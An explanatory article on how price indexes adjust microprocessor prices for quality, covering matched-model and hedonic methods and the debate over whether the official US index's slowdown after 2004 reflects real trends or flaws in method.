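# Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices and the dispute over the slowdown after 2004

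## How price indexes account for better chips

New microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, usually do more work than the ones they replace, often at a similar price. Because price tags alone therefore can't show whether computing has become cheaper, economists try to measure a quality-adjusted price, which leaves out the part of any price change that reflects better or worse quality. Nobody can observe this price directly, and the indexes that estimate it give different results. The official US index fell by nearly half each year in the early 2000s but by only about 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argued that much of this slowdown came from the index's method. The economist Kenneth Flamm and researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency that publishes the index,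 replied that the slowdown is largely real. Much of the disagreement is about how an index should treat a new chip that replaces an old one.

### Separating price from quality

The official figure is one component of the Producer Price Index (PPI), which tracks the average change in the prices that US producers receive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) samples producers and collects prices for about 50,000 items a month, according to *Producer Price Indexes*, a chapter of its handbook of methods. It then averages the price changes, giving more weight to items that bring in more revenue. The index should capture only "pure" price change, according to the bureau's *Quality Adjustment in the Producer Price Index*. If a producer alters a product, BLS has to remove the value of the alteration from the price change.

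Economists calculate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index. Suppose a company sells a million chips at $200 each in two consecutive years, and the second year's chips are 50 percent faster. Revenue doesn't change. If the price index ignores speed, real output doesn't change either, even though customers get 50 percent more computing power. If the index adjusts for speed, it falls by a third and measured output rises by 50 percent.

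Adjusting for quality is fairly easy with simple goods. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*, give the example of a table whose maker switches from maple to oak. BLS subtracts the value of the switch from the price change. The usual measure of that value is the improvement's cost to the producer. This measure can fail for semiconductors, because a new chip can be better than its predecessor and also cheaper to make, and an adjustment based on cost would then count the improvement as a deterioration. According to its handbook chapter, when BLS can find no value for a change, it may have to assume that the whole price difference between the old item and the new one reflects quality.

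### Matched models and hedonic regressions

A matched-model index takes the models on sale in both of two successive periods, averages their price changes, and links the results into a chain. Since a given model's features stay the same throughout its life, its price changes can't reflect changes in quality. A new model enters the calculation only in its second period on the market. The index therefore ignores the gap between the new model's introductory price and the prices of older chips, which amounts to assuming that the gap equals what the extra quality is worth.

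A hedonic index compares new and old models directly, by means of a regression of price on one or more measures of quality. These can be technical features, such as clock speed and the number of processing cores, or scores on a performance test. For two periods the simplest version is

ln(price) = a + b·(quality) + d·(second period)

The last variable, the time dummy, equals 1 for prices from the second period and 0 for prices from the first. The coefficient b shows how much more buyers pay for a better chip within the same period. The coefficient d is the change in the logarithm of price for a chip of fixed quality. The proportional change in price is exp(d) − 1. If d is −0.405, exp(d) is 0.667 and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 33 percent.

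The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now runs a regression of this kind for microprocessors. Because the regression uses logarithms of prices, exp(d) can slightly misstate the change in average dollar prices when prices scatter more widely around the regression line in one period than in the other. The agency's *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) explains that, since January 2024, BLS has corrected for this by multiplying exp(d) by a ratio. The ratio is the average of the exponentiated residuals (the regression's errors) in the second period divided by the same average in the first.

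### Two chips, three answers

A small example shows how much the methods can differ. Chip A, with a performance score of 100, costs $200 in year 1. Chip B, with a score of 150, goes on sale in year 2, also at $200. Assume that quality is proportional to performance, so that a chip with 50% more performance is worth 50% more. This is a simplification, because buyers may value later gains in speed more or less than earlier ones.

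| Method | A cut to $133 in year 2 | A stays at $200 in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | −33% | 0% |
| Price per unit of performance, all listed chips | −33% | −18% |
| Price per unit of performance, new chips only | −33% | −33% |

In year 1 a unit of performance costs $2.00. If the maker cuts A to $133, both chips cost $1.33 a unit in year 2, and the index falls by a third whichever chips it includes. If A stays at $200, it still costs $2.00 a unit, while B costs $1.33. A matched-model index then shows no change, because it tracks only A. The geometric average of the two chips' unit prices is about $1.63, 18 percent below the year 1 price (an ordinary average gives 17 percent). An index of new chips compares A in year 1 with B in year 2 and falls by a third.

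A regression that uses the logarithm of performance as its quality variable, and fixes b at 1 to match the assumption, also gives −18 percent in the right-hand column. If the regression instead estimates b from these prices, the result depends on whether the price of A falls. When A falls to $133, the two chips sell side by side at prices proportional to their performance, and the estimate of b is 1. When A stays at $200, all three prices are the same, so the estimates of b and d are both zero, which implies that performance has no value. Real hedonic indexes avoid this extreme because they cover many chips at many prices, but they still estimate the value of quality from price differences among chips. Those differences become a poorer guide if sellers leave old chips at their original prices.

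The pair is realistic. Adams and Sawyer (2024) point out in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* that Intel, the dominant maker of processors for personal computers, listed its i5-6400 in 2015 and its successor, the i5-7400, in 2017 at the same price, $182. The newer chip ran at a base speed of 3.0 gigahertz, up from 2.7, with the same number of cores, the same cache (fast memory on the chip) and the same power rating. A strict matched-model index shows no change in such a market, however much better the new models are. In the 1990s, before Intel's list prices became rigid, the left-hand column described the market better.

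### Why the methods agreed in the 1990s

In *When Do Matched-Model and Hedonic Techniques Yield Similar Price Measures?*, Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms (2003) worked out when the choice between the two methods hardly matters. The conventional wisdom around 2000 was that hedonic indexes were always better for high-technology goods. Suppose that exactly the same models are on sale in both periods. Average quality is then the same, so the quality terms cancel and d equals the average change in the logarithm of those models' prices, which is a matched-model index. This result is exact whatever quality variables the regression contains.

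If one new model enters, so that M models are on sale in the second period, the coefficient d becomes a weighted average. The price change of the continuing models has a weight of (M − 1)/M. The difference between the new model's quality-adjusted price and the average quality-adjusted price of the models in the earlier period has a weight of 1/M. In the last quarter of 1994, one new Intel desktop chip joined twelve others, which gave it a weight of about 8 percent. The two methods should therefore stay close if the data are detailed enough to follow each unchanged model and frequent enough that few models come or go between observations. With annual data, turnover would be much greater and the gap could widen.

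Aizcorbe and colleagues compared matched-model and hedonic price indexes using quarterly data for 44 Intel desktop processors from 1993 to 1999. At most six processors entered the data and at most four left in any quarter. The matched-model index fell at an average annual rate of 52.5 percent and the hedonic index at 53.0 percent.

The match is close partly because of how the regression was designed. It gave each chip model its own quality term, known as a fixed effect, instead of measuring quality by technical features. Like a matched-model index, such a regression can estimate price change only from chips observed more than once. In the two-chip example with A still at $200, it would also show 0 percent. When the three economists replaced the fixed effects with clock speed and its square, the estimated decline was 48.1 percent a year. They attributed the difference to econometric problems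 in that conventional specification.

The algebra also rests on an economic condition, which *Constructing Price and Quantity Indexes for High Technology Goods* (Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms, 2000), a longer version of the work, had spelled out. Leaving a new chip out of the index for its first period is harmless if buyers bid down the prices of existing chips almost at once, until the remaining price gap reflects the gap in performance. Otherwise, the error depends on how much of the market new chips take. New desktop chips averaged about 6 percent of Intel's quarterly desktop revenue, and departing chips about 1 percent. Under one standard model of demand, the error is roughly the difference between those two shares divided by (σ − 1), where σ measures how readily buyers switch from one chip to another. With σ at 5, a value chosen here only for illustration, the matched-model index would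 understate the fall by about 1.2 percentage points a quarter. That error was tolerable when the index was falling by around 20 percent a quarter, but it would be serious if the index barely moved.

### What lay behind the fall from 1993 to 1999

Two indexes can agree on how much prices fell without showing why they fell. Intel earned very large margins in the 1990s, so prices could have fallen because margins shrank, even without any advance in technology. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe 2005) separated the effects of margins and technology using estimates of Intel's prices, shipments and manufacturing costs from the research firm MicroDesign Resources. The firm started from Intel's list prices, which large buyers may not actually pay, and adjusted them for volume discounts.

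Her method rests on two identities. The change in the average price of a chip equals the change in the quality-adjusted index plus the change in quality. It also equals the change in cost per chip plus the change in the markup over cost. Together, these identities split the change in the index into parts due to cost per chip, markup and quality. The table gives average quarterly changes in logarithms, multiplied by 100, with a minus sign where a component lowered the index.

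| Period | Matched-model index | Cost per chip | Markup | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | −17.1 | +5.5 | −5.8 | −16.8 |
| 1996–99 | −29.3 | +2.5 | −5.8 | −26.0 |
| 1993–99 | −24.4 | +3.7 | −5.8 | −22.3 |

Aizcorbe describes the overall decline as 24 percent a quarter. That figure is a change in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary decline of about 22 percent a quarter, or 62 percent a year. Intel's margin over manufacturing cost shrank from 88 percent of revenue in 1993 to 73 percent in 1999, which accounts for about 6 of the 24 points. Quality improvements account for nearly all the rest. Shrinking markups contributed the same amount before and after 1995, so they cannot explain why the index began to fall faster in the mid-1990s. The published version, *Why Did Semiconductor Price Indexes Fall So Fast in the 1990s?* (Aizcorbe 2006), reached the same conclusions.

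Intel cut manufacturing costs within each family of chips, but over these years the arrival of new families outweighed the savings, as the cost column shows. The last Pentium I cost less than half as much to make as the first, while the first Pentium II cost more than twice as much as the last Pentium I. Manufacturing cost was small compared with the price. A typical chip entered the market at $600 to $1,000 and left it at under $100, and its production cost, once the process had matured, was $50 to $100. These estimates leave out research and chip design, so part of the markup paid for developing the next product.

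In this calculation, "quality" is the gap between the average price, which fell by only 2.1 points a quarter, and the matched-model index, which fell much faster. It does not measure speed or anything else a chip does. The average price barely fell because each new chip entered at the same high price its predecessor had started at. Anything that made old chips lose value faster would therefore be counted as better quality.

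Aizcorbe's *Product Introductions and Price Measures for Microprocessor Chips in the 1990s* examines this weakness. Competition from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Intel's main rival, grew stronger in the mid-1990s. AMD's chips lagged well behind Intel's best before 1995 but had almost caught up by 1998. Intel also began to launch desktop chips far more often, going from one every six to eight quarters early in the decade to nearly one a quarter by 1999. The transistor counts and clock speeds of its leading chips kept improving at their earlier pace, even though the price index began to fall faster. Improvements in cache or in the link between processor and memory might explain the mismatch, or the index might be faulty.

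She describes two ways this fault could arise. First, AMD's chips competed mainly with Intel's older models, which appealed to buyers who did not need the newest technology. If AMD forced down the prices of those models but not introductory prices, the gap between old and new chips would widen, and a matched-model index would count the wider gap as extra quality. If the pressure had fallen equally on all of Intel's chips, the effect on the index would have been temporary. Second, buyers will pay less for a current chip when the next one is only a few months away, so more frequent launches can make the prices of existing chips fall faster even if the technology advances no faster than before. Her model suggests that Intel may have sped up its launches because of AMD, to shift its sales toward newer chips, which faced less competition.

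Aizcorbe presents both effects as theoretical possibilities and does not estimate their size. Either one would have made the index fall too fast in the late 1990s, and some of the slowdown after 2004 would then come from overstating the earlier price declines.

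## The case that the official index missed falling prices

The Producer Price Index (PPI) for microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 26 percent a year from 2004 to 2009 and 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. A price halves in about a year at the first rate and in about eleven years at the last. Aizcorbe's work on the 1990s raised the possibility that the index had fallen too fast before the slowdown, and Byrne and colleagues argued that it fell too slowly afterwards.

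### Why the slowdown looked wrong

The decline in the official index slowed much more than engineering progress did. From 1994 to 2014, Intel took about 1.9 years, on average, to shrink the smallest features on its chips by 30 percent, which roughly halves the area of each component. The pace was the same after 2004 as before. Until the early 2000s, smaller components also allowed each new generation to run at a higher clock speed. Then the heat became too hard to remove and clock speeds stalled, so Intel began putting several processing cores on each chip and improving their design.

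Chip performance kept rising, though more slowly. The usual measure is a set of benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that publishes how long computers take to complete standard tasks. Average scores for new chips rose by 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. The last figure uses the SPEC "rate" score, for which a chip runs many tasks at once and so gets the full benefit of its extra cores. The "speed" score times a single task.

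Byrne and colleagues found that the average introductory list price of Intel's desktop chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no slowdown near the end. Performance rose by 29 percent a year, so a unit of performance became about 31 percent cheaper each year. This is evidence against the idea that quality-adjusted prices stopped falling because each advance had become much more expensive to achieve. If they had stopped falling while chips went on improving, the prices of new chips would have had to rise.

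The 11 percent figure covers only chips with SPEC scores, and the mix of those chips changed. From 2000 to 2004 they were all Pentiums, with none from Intel's budget Celeron line, and their average introductory price was $511. By 2011 they included cheaper models such as the i3-2100, which Intel listed at $120, and the average for 2010–13 was $210. Among chips without scores, the average fell only from $198 to $170. Part of the 11 percent therefore probably reflects a change in which chips had scores. Even so, introductory prices did not rise in either group, which is enough for the argument against the cost explanation.

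### Intel stops cutting its list prices

Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 or 2001 within four quarters of its introduction. It did the same for about 60 percent of the chips it introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. In later data from Adams and Sawyer, no continuing chip's list price changed between the second quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2018.

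The official index was exposed to this change because it relied on published prices. Until 1997 it mostly tracked processors for products such as phones and cars, because a large part of the computer-processor industry did not respond to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The BLS economist Holdway (2001) recounts in *An Alternative Methodology* that the agency filled this gap in January 1997 with prices for orders of 1,000 chips, taken from two trade publications. Byrne and colleagues reproduced the later slowdown with a matched-model index based only on Intel's list prices for desktop chips. That index fell by 50, 23 and 5 percent a year in the three periods. As in the two-chip example, such an index misses any improvement in value that arrives only with new models.

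Performance at a given price shows that the omission was real. According to Adams and Sawyer, Intel chips listed at $200 to $299 had an average score of 3,484 on PassMark, another benchmark, in early 2009 and 11,221 at the end of 2019. That gain of about 11.5 percent a year means the price per unit of performance fell about 10 percent a year, much slower than the 42 percent annual fall that Byrne and his co-authors estimated for 2009–13. The Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to its hedonic regression for desktop processors with the January 2018 data, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018).

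Nobody outside Intel knows why the company stopped cutting list prices. A 2015 draft by Byrne and colleagues linked the change to the decline of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), whose chips had matched or beaten Intel's on price and performance from 2002 to 2006. Intel then pulled ahead, and by 2013 AMD earned more than 85 percent of its processor revenue from chips that sold for under $75. With less competition, Intel could have held its list prices for buyers who cared little about price and offered discounts to the rest. The final version of the paper treats the reason as speculation. Intel may have stopped cutting the prices of old chips, or it may have kept cutting them privately without changing the published lists.

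### Building another index

Byrne and two colleagues began with Intel's quarterly list prices for desktop chips. They found SPEC scores for 177 of the 335 models in their main comparison, or 53 percent (their appendix gives 184 of 373). SPEC publishes one composite score for integer arithmetic, which matters in tasks such as word processing, and another for floating-point arithmetic, which matters in tasks such as speech recognition. They took the geometric mean of the two. If a chip had several test results, they used the median. Their main results use the speed score, and they report that the rate score gives very similar results.

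They then ran the two-period hedonic regression for each pair of adjacent years (2000 and 2001, 2001 and 2002, and so on), with the logarithm of the SPEC score as the only measure of quality. As before, b is the coefficient on quality and d is the coefficient on the second year. Linking the yearly changes gives an index for the whole period. Because each regression covers only two years, the estimated value of performance can change over time. Separate regressions for every year would have been more flexible, but there were too few chips. Even the two-year regression for 2003–04 has only 44 price observations in the preferred version.

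That preferred version, the early-price index, uses at most the first four quarterly prices of each chip, partly because Intel may have given hidden discounts. If its discounts to large buyers grew as a chip aged, the list price would increasingly overstate what they paid. The paper cites a report that Intel gave Dell $4.3 billion in rebates from 2003 to 2007, so large discounts existed, but it is unclear from that total whether they grew as chips aged.

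The other reason applies even if everybody paid the list price. If an old chip's price stays the same as better chips arrive, it becomes a poor buy and its sales should fall. An index weighted by sales would then give it little weight, but sales by model are not public, so the regression has to weight every listed price equally. Leaving out the later prices reduces both problems. Discounts at launch don't bias the trend as long as they don't vary systematically over time or across models, which outsiders can't check. Using only the first price would reduce both problems further, but the sample would be much smaller and the first buyers of a new chip may not be typical.

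Retail prices partly support this reasoning. In *Quality and Price Setting of High-Tech Goods*, Gorodnichenko, Talavera and Vu (2021) collected monthly offers for 654 Intel and AMD processors from 142 American online retailers between April 2009 and December 2012. When new models appeared, the prices of older ones fell only modestly and slowly, while quality-adjusted prices dropped quickly. So, at least for small buyers, prices were rigid at retailers as well as on Intel's published lists. But two older Intel generations kept high, stable prices for most of the period. Gorodnichenko and colleagues suggest that demand for them stayed strong because many owners of older computers could not fit a newer chip without replacing the whole system. If so, some old chips were still selling well, and an index that drops them omits real transactions.

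The reason for using SPEC scores as the only measure of quality is that a benchmark measures what the user gets from a chip, whereas characteristics such as clock speed and cache describe how the engineers achieved it. While clock speed and performance rose together, either could stand in for quality. After 2004 clock speed stalled but performance kept rising, so anyone relying on characteristics had to identify the new sources of improvement and keep updating the list as designs changed.

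### What the new indexes show

For comparison, Byrne and colleagues also estimated indexes from seven characteristics: clock speed, number of cores, number of threads (streams of instructions the chip can handle at once), cache, power, the size of the smallest features and whether the chip has a graphics processor. The table gives average annual changes.

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
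| PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| SPEC score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, full sample | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Characteristics, full sample | −41% | −25% | −12% |

The hedonic indexes agree closely for 2000–04, when Intel was still cutting the prices of most of its older chips. After that, the preferred index shows no slowdown. By 2013 it had fallen to about 11 percent of its 2009 level, while the PPI was still at 78 percent.

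Most of the difference comes from the measure of quality. In 2009–13 the early-price index based on characteristics falls only 8 percentage points a year faster than the PPI. Replacing the characteristics with SPEC scores adds another 28 points. The restriction to early prices also matters for the SPEC-based index, which falls by 42 percent a year with it and 27 percent without it. But in the characteristics-based index, the restriction changes little after 2009, and in 2004–09 it makes the decline slower, the opposite of the effect expected from hidden discounts or dwindling sales.

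As a check on these choices, the three economists used only the price from each chip's first quarter on the market, and the SPEC-based declines were 54, 46 and 47 percent a year. They also added the chip's age to the full-sample regression. Early in the period, older chips were cheaper than new ones with the same score, and later they were more expensive. The economists see the later pattern as consistent with hidden discounts, but it would look the same if the list prices were genuine and Intel had left them unchanged.

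They also checked whether the chips without SPEC scores behaved differently. Matched-model indexes for the two groups have similar trends. In 2009–13 the index fell 5 percent a year for chips with scores and 4 percent for the others, but the comparison is weak evidence for those years because rigid list prices keep any matched-model index nearly flat. A 2014 thesis by Liyang Sun, which Sichel supervised, used other benchmarks to study laptop chips and found that prices fell 20 to 30 percent a year over about a decade. The decline slowed after 2010, though less than in the PPI.

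### One year accounts for nearly half the fall

The annual rate of decline varied widely around the 42 percent average for 2009–13. In the early-price regressions, the values of d are −0.438, −1.027, −0.450 and −0.251, which add up to −2.166. The change from 2010 to 2011, when Intel introduced its Sandy Bridge generation of chips, accounts for 47 percent of that total. Across the other three changes, prices fell by an average of about 32 percent a year.

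The Federal Reserve (2015) publishes a related index, which it uses in its industrial production statistics. It too combines SPEC scores with Intel's introductory prices, but it covers both server and desktop chips and controls for chip class and features of the test computer. Here are the annual changes in the three SPEC-based indexes, calculated from the published coefficients and index levels.

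| Years | Early-price index | Full-sample index | Federal Reserve index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −35% | −16% | −46% |
| 2010–11 | −64% | −35% | −25% |
| 2011–12 | −36% | −37% | −30% |
| 2012–13 | −22% | −18% | −41% |

The early-price and full-sample indexes are close in the last two rows. Two-thirds of the total gap between them, measured in logarithms, comes from 2010–11, so leaving out older prices affects the results mainly around the arrival of one generation of processors.

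The Federal Reserve index falls by an average of 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, close to the early-price index's 42 percent, but it has its smallest decline in the year when the early-price index has its largest. The Federal Reserve based its index on an earlier version of the work by Byrne and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. The difference in timing suggests that the averages are more reliable than any single year's figure. The 22 percent decline in the last year could be the start of a real slowdown or noise.

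### What a faster chip is worth

The size of the decline also depends heavily on b, the coefficient on performance. From 2007–08 to 2011–12, b stays close to 2.6, so a chip with twice the SPEC score of another in the same two-year regression has about six times its predicted price (2^2.6 ≈ 6). The regression applies the same scale to progress over time. If next year's chip scores 20 percent higher and costs the same, the quality-adjusted price falls by 38 percent with b at 2.6. It would fall by 17 percent if quality were proportional to performance (b = 1).

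In the first three regressions, which cover 2000 to 2003, b is between 0.9 and 1.2, so doubling a chip's score roughly doubles its estimated value. The later index could keep falling by more than 40 percent a year, even though performance was improving more slowly, partly because each gain by then counted for much more. Byrne and colleagues repeat the standard caution that such coefficients are not direct evidence of what buyers want. Still, the index relies on a value for performance estimated from the price gaps between Intel's cheap and expensive chips. Those chips may differ in ways that a single-task score doesn't capture, a possibility that later critics took up.

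The regressions based on characteristics explain a little over 70 percent of the variation in prices, on average, against about 45 percent for those based on SPEC scores. The three economists nevertheless distrusted them because they implied that chip quality had barely improved from 2004 to 2010 and not at all from 2010 to 2013. The economists calculated this by multiplying each year's change in average characteristics by the estimated coefficients. The resulting curve looked much like the curve for clock speed, even though the regression included six other characteristics. They argued that anyone who accepts the characteristics index must believe either that chips hardly got better after 2004 or that buyers put almost no value on the improvement.

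That is a good reason to think characteristics miss part of the progress, but it doesn't show how much the missing part is worth. The three economists also tried a regression with both SPEC scores and characteristics. The coefficient on the SPEC score was positive and statistically significant in slightly fewer than half of the year pairs, insignificant in about half, and significantly negative in two. They attributed the mixed results to the overlap between SPEC scores, which summarize performance, and the characteristics that produce that performance.

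## The case that the slowdown was largely real

Sawyer and So first repeated the hedonic regression that Byrne and colleagues had preferred. For 2009–13, their index fell by 45 percent a year, close to the original 42 percent. When they changed the measure of quality, the decline shrank to as little as 9 percent a year.

### From one quality measure to nine

Three Intel chips show how little credit the speed score gives for extra cores.

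| Chip | Cores | SPEC speed | SPEC rate | PassMark | List price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 2 | 73 | 132 | 5,454 | $117 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | 71 | 183 | 11,184 | $339 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | 72 | 328 | 15,972 | $999 |

The speed scores are almost the same, although the last chip costs more than eight times as much as the first. The other two benchmarks rise with the price. Sawyer and So therefore reran the regression with the rate score, and then with nine measures together: both SPEC scores, cores, threads, base clock speed, maximum ("turbo") clock speed, cache per core, power and graphics hardware.

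| Quality measures | Average annual price change, 2009–13 | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed only | −45% | 65% |
| SPEC rate only | −30% | 84% |
| All nine | −9% | 96% |

An F-test compares the errors of the short and long regressions to check whether the eight added measures help explain prices. If the additions were irrelevant, the F statistic would usually be near 1, and a value above about 3 would be very unlikely. In the four pairs of years, it ranged from 62 to 344. Many observations are repeated prices of the same chip, which exaggerates these values, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

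Sawyer and So concluded that the speed-only regression may suffer from omitted variable bias. Faster chips usually also have more cores and cache, so if the regression omits those features, the coefficient on speed includes part of their value. In the replication, that coefficient is about 2.9, compared with about 1.6 when the regression uses the rate score. The regression applies the same coefficient to improvements over time, so the quality-adjusted price falls too fast if speed improves without a matching increase in cores and cache.

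Byrne and colleagues, however, had reported very similar results with either score. They did not publish the rate-score estimates, and Sawyer and So do not discuss the conflict, so a difference of 15 percentage points a year between the results from the two scores remains unexplained.

To show how sensitive the index is, Sawyer and So also ran regressions with every possible combination of the nine measures, 512 in all, including one with no quality measure. The average decline was 14 percent a year, and no other combination gave a decline as fast as SPEC speed alone. The preferred result of Byrne and colleagues is clearly unusual, but the 512 regressions are not independent evidence, because they all use the same prices and draw on the same list of variables. A quarter of them contain neither SPEC score, and a different list would have produced a different average.

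The nine-measure regression also has a serious problem. Its coefficient on SPEC speed is negative in all four pairs of years, which implies that buyers pay less for a faster chip when the other measures are equal. The average coefficient is −1.95 for the speed score and +1.95 for the rate score. If Intel improves a chip's design so that both scores rise by 20 percent, with the same cores, clock speeds, cache and power, the two effects cancel out on average and the better design gets no extra value. This is the kind of progress that Byrne and colleagues said technical characteristics would miss. The regression's close fit doesn't rule out this problem, because a regression can explain why some chips cost more than others in the same year and still undervalue improvements from one year to the next.

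### Production costs and design families

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, argues that even a perfect benchmark would not be enough to adjust prices for quality. A chip's price depends on what it costs to make as well as on what buyers will pay, and technical features affect both. More cache takes up more silicon, for example. Intel tests its finished chips and sorts them by speed, power use and working features, and each batch yields only a limited number of the best ones. Two chips with equal benchmark scores can therefore have different production costs.

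He illustrates the danger with a simulated market of 10 million chips. Performance depends on clock speed, design and whether a chip has a turbo mode. Turbo adds little to performance but $2,000 to the production cost. Between the two periods, clock speeds rise by 500 units and the cost of making a chip with given features falls by $10. The true quality-adjusted price therefore falls by $10. Regressions with a full set of features recover that figure, but a regression with performance alone gives a fall of $75.

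The error arises because the regression overstates the value of performance. One more unit of clock speed adds $4 to the price, but chips with higher performance more often have the expensive turbo mode, so the regression estimates that each unit of performance adds $4.13. At that rate, 500 more units should raise the average price by $2,065. The actual rise is $1,990, and the regression attributes the $75 difference to falling prices.

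The direction of this error depends on the costs Flamm chose. If turbo added $1,000 to the cost instead of $2,000, the same calculation would put the value of a unit of performance at about $3.76 and show prices rising by about $110. The $65 error is also less than 1 percent of the average simulated chip's price in the first period, which is about $7,600. The simulation proves that leaving out features can bias the index, but it can't show that the bias made Intel's prices seem to fall too fast.

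Flamm's own hedonic index covers all of Intel's listed desktop chips, at every available price. He ran a separate regression for each pair of successive months with price lists, 162 pairs between 1996 and 2014. The regressions include a long list of chip features and a variable for each architecture, or family of designs. The table gives annual rates of change.

| Period | Hedonic index | Matched-model index | PPI |
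|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001–Apr 2004 | −49.6% | −48.9% | −47.1% |
| Apr 2004–Jan 2006 | −9.6% | −10.7% | −25.2% |
| Jan 2006–Jan 2009 | −35.4% | −31.5% | −29.0% |
| Jan 2009–Nov 2010 | −13.3% | −6.2% | −10.7% |
| Nov 2010–Jul 2014 | −3.5% | −2.3% | −4.2% |

Prices nearly stopped falling in 2004, when clock speeds stalled, but dropped quickly again after Intel introduced its Core 2 Duo chips in 2006. At the rate in the last row, prices would take almost 20 years to halve.

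Including architecture variables seems to address the objection that chip characteristics miss improvements in design. Flamm shows that architecture and five features explain about 99 percent of the variation in SPEC scores among Intel's processors, and he concludes that the scores add little to a regression that already includes those variables. He accepts that a benchmark may partly stand in for architecture in a regression that omits it, as Sawyer and So's does.

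But Flamm's index also leaves out the initial gain from a new chip family, because his regression gives each family its own variable. When a family first goes on sale, that variable captures the whole average gap between its prices and those of older chips with the same features. In the earlier two-chip example, suppose chip A stays at $200 and chip B belongs to a new family. The regression attributes B's advantage to its architecture and shows no fall in price, just as a matched-model index would. In later months the new family is on sale in both periods being compared, so the initial gain never enters the index. Once Intel had largely stopped cutting list prices, almost the only thing that could lower the index was a better-value chip joining an existing family. Flamm's 3.5 percent is therefore weak evidence about how much cheaper each new generation made computing.

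Slower growth in performance supports the critics more directly. Flamm estimates that the SPEC speed scores of Intel's desktop chips rose by about 58 percent a year for integer tasks and 64 percent for floating-point tasks in 1995–2000. These rates fell to 33 and 34 percent in 2000–04 and to 17 and 25 percent in 2005–16. Quality-adjusted prices could have kept falling at their old pace only if the prices of new chips had dropped faster or each gain in performance had become more valuable. Sawyer and So's benchmark regressions also show a slowdown at the end of their period. Between 2012 and 2013, the quality-adjusted price fell by 23 percent when they measured performance by the speed score and by 11 percent when they used the rate score. Each was the smallest of the four declines estimated with that score.

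### Looking for hidden discounts

Because Flamm used every listed price, his index could miss price cuts that Intel made privately on older chips. He tested for such cuts with the prices of 163 Intel desktop models at American online retailers from 2000 to 2010. If Intel had begun after 2006 to give discounts that grew as chips aged, and retailers had benefited, retail prices should have started to fall faster with age relative to list prices. Flamm found no such change. Before 2006, a chip's retail price fell by about 0.7 percent with each month of age if its list price stayed the same. The decline was slightly slower after that, but the difference was not statistically significant.

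Byrne and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this test that Intel could have given discounts only to large buyers while small buyers still paid the list price. The relationship between list and retail prices would then stay the same whatever the large buyers paid. Flamm answers that the two markets are linked, because computer makers resell their surplus chips to distributors and retailers. That is plausible, but direct sales of boxed processors to small computer makers and retailers are only about 20 percent of Intel's volume, and nobody outside the company can observe the prices in its large contracts. His retail data also stop in 2010, just before list prices became most rigid.

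Hidden discounts could distort the early-price index as well. Flamm cites evidence from the European Commission's antitrust case that Intel gave large computer makers heavy discounts before 2006, even on its newest chips. If those discounts later shrank, large buyers' prices for new chips fell more slowly than list prices, and the early-price index overstated the decline. Intel's economic expert in the same case said that production of a new processor typically starts at low volumes and takes three to five quarters to build up. An index of the first four quarterly prices may therefore give a lot of weight to months with few sales. Byrne and colleagues had worried instead about giving too much weight to old chips that few people still bought.

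### The method that BLS uses now

BLS stopped publishing a separate PPI for microprocessors in March 2015 because the index no longer met the agency's publication standards. Flamm thinks the reason was confidentiality. Since then, BLS has included microprocessor prices only in broader published indexes, such as those for integrated microcircuits, so nobody outside the agency can check how the new method affects an official microprocessor index.

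BLS adopted hedonic price estimation for desktop chips in January 2018 and extended it to server chips with the July 2018 data, released that August (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*, 2018). The server regression uses the SPEC rate score instead of PassMark. By January 2024, when BLS added its bias correction, the method also covered notebook chips.

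For desktop chips, BLS runs a new regression every quarter on prices from that quarter and the one before. Sawyer and So's design excludes chips introduced more than 15 months earlier. Intel guarantees some business processors for that long, so chips within the limit should still be selling in quantity. The rule serves much the same purpose as the early-price restriction but keeps each chip slightly longer.

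The regression always includes the time dummy and the PassMark score, which averages eight tests and uses all of a chip's cores. BLS then chooses among seven technical characteristics by cross-validation. It divides the observations into ten parts, estimates candidate regressions on nine and predicts the prices in the tenth. It does this for each part, then repeats the whole process 500 times with different random divisions. This shows how many characteristics give accurate predictions without fitting the noise. BLS then picks the combination of that size that best fits the full sample. The choice can change every quarter, so the agency doesn't have to decide in advance which features will matter.

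In a trial of this method on data from early 2009 to the third quarter of 2017, quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 11 percent a year. The published index levels imply that the decline slowed from about 26 percent a year until early 2011 to about 6 percent a year after that. Sawyer and So concluded that the old matched-model index had missed some of the decline after 2009, "but not dramatically so". If BLS had used the new estimates for desktop chips, its microprocessor index would have fallen by 39 percent in total instead of 31 percent. That comparison leaves notebook and server chips unadjusted, and Sawyer and So expected a larger difference if those were adjusted too.

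The trial also repeats a weakness of the nine-measure regression. BLS requires PassMark in every regression because a benchmark can capture improvements that the technical characteristics miss. Yet PassMark's coefficient is negative in 18 of the 34 quarterly regressions, so a higher score for a chip with the same selected characteristics counts as lower quality. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this because it selects for accurate price predictions, not for a sensible value for performance. The method may still understate price declines that come from better design.

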